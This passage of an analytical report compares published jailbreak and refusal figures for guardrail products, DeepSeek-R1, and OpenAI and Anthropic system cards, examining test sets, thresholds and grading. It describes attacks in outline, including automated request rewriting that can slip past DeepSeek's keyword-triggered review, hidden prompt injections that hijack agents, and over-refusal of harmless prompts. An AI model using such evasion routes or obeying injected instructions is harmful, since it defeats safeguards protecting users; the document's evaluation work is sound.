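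Settings mattered even more within the cloud products. AWS's filter caught 88.1% of the toxic messages at its most sensitive setting and 42.8% at its least sensitive. Azure's caught 84.0% and 3.6%. On NeuralTrust's test, a customer would get close to AWS's advertised "up to 88%" only by choosing the most sensitive setting. The names of settings can also mislead. NeuralTrust calls its highest threshold "strict" because the detector blocks a message only when its confidence is very high, while Unit 42 uses the same word for settings that block the most.

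### Which prompts NeuralTrust used

NeuralTrust built the jailbreak and toxicity tests around its own attack categories and stories from five industries. It acknowledges that this gives it a "home-field advantage" and calls the results for AWS and Azure indicative. The jailbreaks fall into eight families, and the overall rates match a plain average of the eight. NeuralTrust's average lead was about five points on the four families that AWS handled best, which include attempts to override instructions or extract a system prompt, and about 31 points on the other four. The 18-point overall lead therefore depends on NeuralTrust weighting disguised and fragmented attacks as heavily as obvious ones. The false positive rate also varied by industry, from 0.6% for airlines to 5.7% for energy companies.

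NeuralTrust tested two more of its products on held-out splits of their training corpora, and did not include AWS or Azure in these tests. Fomin found that detectors do better on examples from the same sources as their training data. One of these products detects instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other material that a model reads, and NeuralTrust advertises a 99.8% detection rate for it. Two sources supplied 94% of the attacks in its test, and it caught nearly all of them, but it caught 81.1% of the 53 attacks hidden in pages for web-browsing agents.

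*Benchmarking Jailbreak Detection* (El Qadi, 2025), an article that NeuralTrust updated in October 2026, provides a useful check on the company's earlier report by comparing the products on public datasets. It also adds Google's Model Armor to the comparison.

| | NeuralTrust | AWS | Azure | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks or harmful requests caught** | | | | |
| NeuralTrust's own jailbreaks | 92.0% | 74.1% | 33.0% | not tested |
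| JailbreakBench attack prompts | 94.9% | 82.8% | 78.4% | 92.0% |
| HarmBench | 63.7% | 54.0% | 35.5% | 67.8% |
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| NeuralTrust's own harmless prompts | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| XSTest safe prompts | 19.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% | 11.6% |

On the JailbreakBench attacks, NeuralTrust's lead over Azure shrinks from 59 points to under 17, and Google does better than NeuralTrust on both HarmBench and XSTest. AWS and Azure go from almost no false alarms to flagging more than a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts. XSTest is meant to be difficult, which explains some of the increase, but the set-up may explain more. The later test used each product's default configuration, and may have included filters for harmful content as well as the attack detectors. NeuralTrust's original lead therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to other people's prompts, though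 the two sets of results can't show how much of it came from NeuralTrust writing its own.

### What the testers stand to gain

Security vendors have the staff, accounts and budgets to test commercial filters, which many academics lack. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, Palit and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh found 13 security tools for language models but tested only seven, because many companies with proprietary tools didn't take part. The researchers suggest that covering the whole market would need a larger budget or a partner with enough influence to bring vendors in.

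A vendor also benefits when it finds gaps in the products its customers already have. Its choices of prompts, labels and thresholds can favour its own product even if the results aren't invented. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point out in *BELLS-O* that the AI Guardrails Index, a comparison of 24 systems, comes from a vendor whose own products top most of its categories. GuardionAI, another vendor, ranks its own filter first in its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, with 84.6% of attacks caught, against 27.9% for Azure and 5.7% for AWS. Its filter's FPR was 16.3%, against 2.4% for Azure and 0.3% for AWS, so this comparison, too, wasn't made at matched FPRs.

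Commercial interest can't explain all of these results. NeuralTrust has no obvious reason to favour AWS over Azure, yet it puts AWS well ahead on jailbreaks, while GuardionAI puts Azure ahead. The difference more likely comes from the choice of prompts. Palit and Woods, who have nothing to sell, also measured a low detection rate for Azure. Its attack detector caught 36.4% of the attacks in their own dataset and 38.9% of those in a public one, close to NeuralTrust's 33.0%.

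Both main testers also published results that don't help their sales, and these deserve more trust than the leads in the headline results. Unit 42 reported that two platforms gave no harmful answers to the 123 attacks with the input filters on. El Qadi recommends Google's filter for customers who most want to avoid false alarms.

Independent testers also have to choose which prompts to label harmless. Waibl and colleagues, who had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and included no guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems. The commercial filter Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of their jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. They had put harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers and labelled the resulting prompts harmless. On the public dataset that Palit and Woods used, the same product's false positive rate was 0.7%.

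### What would let an outsider check the results

The consultancy Wavestone, which had no filter of its own in the comparison, tested nine products in their default configurations for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. The AWS, Azure and Google filters all had F1 scores above 80%. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI flagged every prompt, while Protect AI's LLM Guard flagged none, which suggests that their default settings weren't usable. In a further test with an automated attack tool, the three cloud filters each blocked 95% to 97% of the attacks.

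That is nearly three times the rate that NeuralTrust measured for Azure. Wavestone ran the filters around one of Google's small Gemma models, so the total may include the model's refusals. The tool's attacks may also have been easier, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. Wavestone has no competing product, which removes one reason to doubt its results, but its report is the hardest of the three to check.

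To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact prompts and their labels. Unit 42 names the source of its attacks but doesn't identify the 123 it selected. Wavestone says only that its prompts came from Hugging Face, which hosts a huge number of datasets, and that about a third were malicious. In *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here*, Guardrails AI says it has released both the data and the code behind the AI Guardrails Index. That would let outsiders check the prompts for bias, regardless of who chose them.

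The settings should include the threshold, the product tier and which filters were on. Vendors can also state whether the products were compared at matching operating points. *Gate AI* (2026), another vendor's paper, reports its product's results at a fixed false positive rate of 1% and marks which comparisons with Lakera are matched.

Test dates matter because a provider can change a cloud filter without the customer installing anything. NeuralTrust gives the day of its July comparison and the cloud regions it used. El Qadi's article is less clear because it describes testing all the products in the same week of October but also dates the AWS and Azure results to July.

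Each filter's result on each prompt would clear up errors that summary tables can't. These results would show what happened to the seven attacks missing from Unit 42's count for Platform 1. They would also explain how NeuralTrust's filter caught 94.9% of the JailbreakBench attack prompts, when El Qadi lists only 100 of them and the percentage should therefore be a whole number.

AWS's service terms, updated in May 2026, allow customers to test its services and publish the results, provided they disclose everything needed to replicate the test. Read strictly, that includes the prompts. Anyone who publishes such a test also agrees to let AWS test their products and publish the results, even if their own terms forbid it.

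## DeepSeek-R1: the developer's safety figures and the outside tests

DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in January 2025. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A downloaded copy stays the same, whereas a cloud platform can change its filters overnight. DeepSeek also offers R1 as an online service with a separate safety check around it. The published rates of harmful answers to jailbreaks, which range from 4.3% to 100%, may all be correct.

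### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek reports its safety results in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), its paper on how it trained the model. The supplementary information for the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), includes a safety report with the same sections.

DeepSeek's online service uses what the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message for words from a fixed list. If it finds one, it sends the message and the reply to DeepSeek-V3 with 11 safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the exchange. The standards cover advice on weapons and hacking, but also profanity and predictions of stock market crashes.

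DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public datasets: HarmBench, XSTest, Simple Safety Tests, Do-Not-Answer, a set of attack prompts from Anthropic, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. With the risk control system on, R1's average safety score was 95.0%, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B (95.3%). With it off, R1 averaged 85.9%, the lowest in the comparison. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%, because DeepSeek gives only one R1 score for each of the other five datasets and uses it in both averages. It took four of those five from HELM, a public leaderboard at Stanford University, so it probably never tested R1 on them both with and without the risk control system.

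DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to copyright, since R1 will supply song lyrics when asked. That can't be the whole explanation. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests concern copyrighted material, and R1 gave unsafe responses to 65% of the requests. Even if it failed every copyright item, it must also have failed more than half of the others. (DeepSeek's percentages fit a set of 300 requests better than the full 400. If 100 of those 300 concerned copyright, R1 still failed nearly half of the rest.)

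The copyright explanation fits R1's final answers better. In DeepSeek's results labelled "hide cot", the judge presumably didn't see the chain of thought, R1's written reasoning. In those results, 42% of responses were unsafe, and copyright could account for most of them. For nearly a quarter of the requests, the harmful material was apparently only in the reasoning, which anyone who runs the weights can read. DeepSeek also found HarmBench's usual judge unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from tests that kept the original judge.

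DeepSeek then wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from terrorism to marital fidelity. English translations brought the total to 1,120. To make a jailbreak version, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with wrappers from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o labelled each response unsafe, safe or rejected, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample.

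| | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | V3 alone | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: unsafe | 65.0% | 10.7% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek's questions: unsafe | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek's questions: rejected | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 50.4% |
| Questions in jailbreaks: unsafe | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 26.2% | 12.1% |
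| Questions in jailbreaks: rejected | 1.9% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 57.3% | 21.9% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek describes the safety of R1 by itself as "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o. The results for plain questions support that, but with jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. OpenAI's filters may explain some of that gap, because DeepSeek says other companies' results include any external protection those companies use.

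The risk control system stopped 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded (1 − 4.3/85.9) and 66% of the unsafe answers to plain questions. It is odd for a guardrail to do better against jailbreaks than against plain questions. One likely reason is that the first of the 11 standards includes a warning to V3 about role-play and other manipulation. Long jailbreak wrappers may also contain more of the listed keywords, so more of those conversations reach V3.

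This protection also blocked some safe answers. With the system on, the share of unsafe responses to plain questions fell by 16.7 percentage points, but rejections rose by 21.7 points. The extra five points must have come from answers that GPT-4o had labelled safe, so the system withdrew about 7% of R1's safe answers. DeepSeek doesn't report a rate for everyday messages, but it is probably much lower, because these questions were all on sensitive subjects.

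DeepSeek's test in 50 languages is harder to interpret because of its scoring. A safe answer earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe answer none, so a service that rejected every question would have scored 80%. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with risk control, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Cisco's 50 prompts

DeepSeek's safety report uses leaderboard results from April 2025, so it came after the best-known outside test. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published that test on 31 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automated jailbreak algorithm on each. Software checked the replies for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The algorithm found a working jailbreak for all 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50.

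The 50 items were plain requests that the algorithm turned into jailbreaks, though Fortune describes them as common jailbreak prompts. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, to zero. This mainly makes a model give the same reply to the same prompt, though ITPro writes that it made the models follow their safety guardrails as strictly as possible. DeepSeek avoids this setting in its own capability tests, partly because it makes models like R1 repeat themselves.

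If the algorithm's true success rate on HarmBench were p, it would succeed on 50 random requests in a row with probability p⁵⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives the lowest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.942

Cisco can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 94%. The attack could still have failed on about 20 of HarmBench's 400 text requests. The bound applies only to this algorithm and this dataset. Cisco reports no run without jailbreaks, so the bound doesn't show how often R1 refuses a plain request. It also doesn't show how useful the harmful answers were.

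It is also slightly unclear which categories Cisco tested. Cisco writes that HarmBench has seven categories of harm and that the 50 requests it used covered six. If the missing category was copyright, the 50 came from HarmBench's other 300 requests, and requests for song lyrics can't explain any of the result.

According to ITPro, Cisco also tested OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. SecurityWeek gives attack success rates of 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for the others, and Capacity identifies the 36% as Claude's. One reader commented under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o didn't do much better than R1. A rate of 96% is 48 successes out of 50, two fewer than R1's total, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test showed that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview or Claude, but not that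 it was the weakest of the six.

Cisco also suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good responses), may have compromised R1's safety. The test can't establish that, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which is also a reasoning model, resisted the attack best. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, gives the simpler explanation that R1 had not had extensive safety training. DeepSeek did train a separate model on 106,000 labelled examples to reward safe responses, but it used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

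A weaker version of Cisco's suggestion has some support. V3 and R1 share a base model, and the academic study found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. DeepSeek's jailbreak results, 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1, also indicate that R1 is less safe. Something in R1's additional training, or missing from it, evidently made the model easier to jailbreak.

Cisco had a commercial reason to publicise the result, because it sells AI Defense, a security product that uses a similar testing method. Its post also recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails.

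### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported even larger differences between DeepSeek's models and American ones. It compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (30 September 2025), R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

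R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better. CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could hijack AI agents working on a user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on the leading American models.

NIST's summary says the evaluation used public and private benchmarks, but it doesn't identify the malicious requests or the jailbreak, or state how many requests there were. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. NIST's 94% for DeepSeek is just below TechRepublic's range, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of requests.

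TechRepublic also writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' services. That could be true of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, which are open-weight, but not of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI must have reached those through an online service, where the vendor may run filters. So when CAISI measured the 94% and the 8%, the American models may have had extra protection that DeepSeek's models lacked.

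Filters probably don't explain the whole gap. If the jailbreak test's reference models included gpt-oss, and CAISI ran it without added filters, then an American open-weight model complied with at most about 12% of the requests.

The government has a clear interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI's stated mission includes representing US interests abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. It also withholds its test prompts, so a reader could reasonably be suspicious of its results. The best reason to believe the 94% figure is that DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, measured 85.9% for R1.

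### Why the rates differ

DeepSeek's 85.9% and CAISI's 94% are both rates for models without DeepSeek's risk control system, while the 4.3% is for R1 with it. A company that downloads the weights doesn't get that system, so the higher rates are the relevant ones. Someone using DeepSeek's own website should be better protected.

Cisco doesn't say whether it ran the weights or used an online service. If it ran the weights, its result fits well with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek gave each jailbroken question one randomly chosen wrapper, whereas Cisco counted a success if its algorithm found any jailbreak that worked. Suppose each attempt succeeds 85.9% of the time, independently of the others:

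| Attempts allowed per request | Chance of breaking one request | Chance of breaking all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 87% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, but an algorithm that can retry needs to be only slightly more effective to raise the success rate from 86% to 100%.

If Cisco used DeepSeek's own service, the results are harder to reconcile. The risk control system may have been weaker in January, or may not have covered the interface Cisco used. The keyword list may be another weakness. DeepSeek's jailbreak test added wrappers to existing questions, so the software could presumably still find any listed words in those questions. Cisco describes its algorithm as an advance on its earlier Tree of Attacks with Pruning method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request. Rewriting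 can remove the keywords, and then V3 would never review the conversation. The 4.3% figure may therefore understate the risk from attacks of this kind.

Attacks also vary in strength. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reports that Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, obtained harmful content in 45% of its tests. That figure is between DeepSeek's rates for plain questions and for jailbreaks, as one might expect if the tests used weaker attacks or mixed plain questions with jailbreaks.

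The rate of unsafe answers also depends on the subject of the questions. Without jailbreaks or risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of DeepSeek's questions on moral and ethical issues, 28.9% on illegal activity and 32.5% on harmful behaviour. DeepSeek's average unsafe rate is lowered by questions about family duties and fidelity in marriage, which have no equivalent in HarmBench.

DeepSeek and Cisco also judged responses by different criteria. DeepSeek's judge checked whether a response met ethical standards, so a discriminatory remark could count as unsafe. Cisco looked for an "affirmative answer", which could include a reply that agrees to help but contains little of use. Such a reply would score low under the StrongREJECT scoring rule (Souly et al.).

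DeepSeek did disclose the problem. It published the 85.9% figure, acknowledged that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and advised companies that deploy R1 to add a similar risk control system. It also published the prompt that V3 uses to review conversations. But a company that used the same set-up would have to run V3, which is as large as R1, alongside R1. It would also need its own keyword list, because DeepSeek describes its list only in general terms.

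None of these outside tests confirms the 4.3%. CAISI tested the models' weights, and Cisco's results are of little use here unless we know how it accessed R1. To check DeepSeek's figure, a tester could send the same jailbreaks to the weights and to the official service in the same week, and have one judge label all the replies. The test should also include harmless questions that contain likely trigger words, to measure how many of those replies the service withdraws.

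### Later Chinese models

CAISI has continued to test Chinese models, mostly for capability. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost but has no refusal or jailbreak results. Its joint report with the UK AI Security Institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers what the model can do in cyberattacks.

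CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measures refusals and explains its method much better than NIST's 2025 summary. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent each model the requests unaltered, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It did worse on sensitive biological questions, answering them more often than the American models did but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

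The result for cyber requests is far below R1-0528's 94%, although the requests and jailbreaks may have differed. With only 30 requests, each one changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points. The result makes it harder to argue that CAISI designs its tests to make every Chinese model look unsafe.

CAISI also describes the set-up that its 2025 summary left unclear. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards, as a customer hosting them might. It tested the American models through online services with their usual safeguards on. CAISI warns that tests through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. The comparison is fair for a customer choosing between downloading a Chinese model and renting an American one, but it is a poor way to judge how well the companies trained their models to refuse.

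Another CAISI test shows how much the wording of a request can affect a refusal rate. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws with no malicious purpose stated. A dataset of openly malicious requests would have missed this. Someone who has the weights can also alter a model to remove its refusals, so even a perfect rejection rate on attack prompts wouldn't show that an open-weight model is safe from misuse.

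## Refusal rates in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards

DeepSeek put its safety results in an appendix to a research paper, while OpenAI and Anthropic put theirs in system cards, which are long documents about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment. Anthropic publishes a card with each model release, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

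Buyers are most likely to find a developer's own figures on how well a model resists harmful requests in the system cards. Developers can revise these cards after publication. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra on three dates in September 2026, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test, so anyone quoting a figure from a card should note the date.

### What the September 2026 cards measure

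OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out within three weeks of each other. Their main tests of harmful requests and attacks are these:

| Test | Source of the prompts | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, difficult conversations | Based on real use of OpenAI's products; private | Responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow |
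| Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Attack programs that OpenAI aimed at its earlier models; private | Attacks refused |
| Astra, multi-turn jailbreaks | Attack programs from OpenAI's internal testing; private | Cases in which the model resisted every attempt |
| Astra, instructions hidden in outside material | 1,810 attacks chosen by Gray Swan, an outside company | Chance that at least one attack works in 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
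| Opus 5.5, single requests and conversations | Anthropic's standard tests; apparently private | Harmless responses |
| Opus 5.5, requests to an agent | Anthropic's tests; apparently private | Malicious requests refused and legitimate tasks assisted |

None of these tests seems to use a public attack dataset, even an adapted one. Only the fixed-jailbreak and agent tests count refusals directly. In the first test, a reply that safely helps with part of a request scores as high as a refusal, so an outsider who counts only refusals on similar prompts would get a lower figure than OpenAI's without contradicting it.

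OpenAI explains how it built its own three test sets but not how large they are. It gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreaks, which let a reader estimate the number of prompts. For example, a refusal rate of 95% with an interval of two points either way would imply about 450 independent prompts.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many prompts it used to measure the refusal rates on its cyber jailbreaks, which were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 200 prompts, the uncertainty on the 91.5% would be about four points either way. Even then, the gap between the models is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of prompts may have widened it. OpenAI used attack programs to generate the card's fixed jailbreaks, which were designed to get past earlier GPT models, and says it expected those models to do worse on them. If the cyber set was made the same way, the 32.5-point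 gap probably overstates how much better Astra would do than Sol on attacks that weren't designed to get past Sol.

Half of the fixed jailbreaks came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The refusal rate on that half best indicates how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks, because the other half presumably resembles its training data more closely.

OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the model in production, so customers should be better protected than the scores suggest.

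In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic gives the direction of each change without a rate or a count. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks. The bad results are credible because Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate them. However, "slightly" could mean a tenth of a percentage point or two points.

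### Newer models

A good score for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, ten weeks after the Astra card. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as having adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI also tightened its default restrictions on high-risk cyber requests. It concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, which a buyer could not tell from an improved refusal rate alone.

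Anthropic's newest release is harder for outside testers to score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only Fable is open to everyone. When Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A tester who looked only at the final reply could record a blocked attack as an answered one.

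Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and says that the safeguards are just as robust. Both statements can be true if most of the removed blocks were false alarms. But a weaker filter would also block less, so the drop alone doesn't show that they were. Checking this requires comparing the share of attacks each version catches on the same prompts.

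### StrongREJECT and near-perfect scores

OpenAI used to report results on a jailbreak test that outsiders could at least partly repeat. The test was based on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 forbidden questions from Souly and colleagues. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on the test, according to the security vendor Promptfoo's article *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. In its card for that model, OpenAI reported that the Instant version scored below GPT-5.1 Instant but above an October version of GPT-5 Instant, while GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the Instant version's errors to the grader and the rest to an apparent regression on some illicit requests.

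OpenAI can't have used Souly and colleagues' scoring unchanged. Their scale gives more points for more harmful help, so 0.878 would mean the model assists nearly every attacker, whereas higher scores on OpenAI's scale mean safer responses. The figure also doesn't match a whole number of safe responses to the 313 questions, since 274 would give 0.875 and 275 would give 0.879. OpenAI may have used a different number of prompts, sampled several replies to each or given partial credit. An outsider would need those details, as well as the questions, to reproduce the score.

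Neither jailbreak test in the Astra card uses StrongREJECT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two smaller models, lists only a multi-turn test under jailbreaks. OpenAI retired several other tests because recent models scored near the maximum on them, and it may have dropped StrongREJECT for the same reason.

The original grading still has an advantage over counting refusals, because it averages ratings of how specific and how convincing each unrefused answer is. If a model agrees to help with a fraud but offers only vague remarks, rated 0 for specificity and 0.25 for convincingness, the answer scores 0.125. A detailed plan rated 1 and 0.75 would score 0.875, but a refusal count would record both replies as the same failure.

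Averaging can hide that difference again when scores are near perfect. The two invented models below answer all 313 questions, and the last row subtracts the average harm from 1, so that higher is better:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals (score 0) | 310 | 289 |
| Vague answers (score 0.125) | 0 | 24 |
| Fully useful answers (score 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal rate | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| Average harm | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
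| Reversed score | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Model A has the better refusal rate, but it is the one that gave three attackers everything they asked for. Readers could see this if developers published the distribution of scores as well as the average.

Small differences between scores near the top can be meaningful if the test is large enough. On 313 questions, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is equivalent to a drop from about 16 fully harmful answers to three, which is unlikely to be luck. A rise from 0.990 to 0.997 is equivalent to a drop from three to one, which could easily be luck. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside material, resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, a gain of under four points that cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

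### Kaur's audit and the four flagged prompts

Readers can judge how far to trust a rate only if they know how many trials produced it. Kaur looked for that information in nine public documents about leading models, published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025. Across all nine, only one result included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None reported how strongly failures clustered, for instance whether a model that failed on one prompt also tended to fail on similar ones.

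Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. The review doesn't cover any of the 2026 cards. OpenAI's descriptions of its Astra tests omit set sizes, which suggests that the problem persists, although the intervals on the fixed jailbreaks are an improvement.

The only complete result is apparently from Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out harmful prompts, and four responses (1.2%) were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, so the result is informative despite the small number of failures.

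It is less clear what the 1.2% is a rate of. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts with a problem and not the number of harmful responses. If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts could account for anything from four to 20 harmful responses:

4 / 1,640 = 0.24%  and  20 / 1,640 = 1.22%

Anthropic noted that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it, which narrows the range only slightly. If Anthropic flagged prompts by their average score, this range is wrong, because occasional harmful responses to the other 324 prompts could have gone unnoticed. The card doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per response.

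Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant to deployment, since a user receives one response at a time. For an attacker willing to try the same prompt five times, the rate per prompt is the better guide, provided that one bad response was enough to flag the prompt. A system card could report both rates without extra testing.

### Public and private test sets

OpenAI had good reasons to move from StrongREJECT to its own prompts. Developers can train on public prompts, deliberately or not, and several of the guard models in Young's study did much worse on newly written attacks than on published ones. A developer may also learn little about a model released in 2026 from public questions that challenged the models of 2024. Private sets can draw on what users type, which a company could hardly publish without exposing their conversations.

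But a developer can still train on a private test set. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI disclosed that both of its prompt-injection tests were "splits of the data we used for training" and so didn't measure how the model would handle new attacks. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this. To protect a test, the developer has to hold it out of training, as OpenAI says it did with the attackers in Astra's multi-turn test.

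Private tests also prevent outsiders from checking the grading. OpenAI found the grader errors in the GPT-5.2 results when it investigated a drop in the score. A developer has less reason to look for errors after a score rises, so the errors that remain are more likely to inflate the score. With a public set, anyone can read the replies and dispute the grades.

Kaur proposes that independent bodies maintain held-out sets and control access to them. This would make it harder to train on the prompts and stop developers from choosing them, but readers would have to trust the independent body. More simply, a developer could already report results on one public set, with the exact settings, alongside results on its private sets. Outsiders could rerun the public test. If a model did far better on the public set than on the private attacks, readers would know not to rely on the public score.

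### What the outside testers checked

Gray Swan's test of Astra is the closest thing in the two cards to an outside check on an attack rate. The company, which sells automated attack tools, tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could lead an agent to steal data, delete it or make unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

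Gray Swan's result agrees in direction with OpenAI's internal finding but is less favorable. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success that OpenAI measured, and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is nearly three times that. Its attacks were evidently stronger, or its scenarios harder, than those in OpenAI's test.

Most of the other outside evaluators named examined different questions. OpenAI lists the UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra under alignment and monitorability (whether people can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning), and Apollo Research's work under alignment. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the evaluation organisation METR on whether the model could speed up AI research. These are serious tests, but a buyer shouldn't take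 the names as evidence that anyone outside had verified a refusal rate.

Outside testers also searched for jailbreaks in Astra, and OpenAI says it fixed problems they found. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. How much that should reassure a customer depends on how many people searched, how long they spent, what access they had, and whether they could find such a jailbreak in a model known to have one.

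## Whether a system prompt holds: testing steerability claims

System cards mostly report how often a model refuses requests its developer wants it to refuse. A company that pays to use the model also writes its own rules into the system prompt, such as keeping a discount code secret or answering only in English. In 2023, Mistral made an unusually testable claim about one such prompt.

### Mistral 7B and its safety prompt

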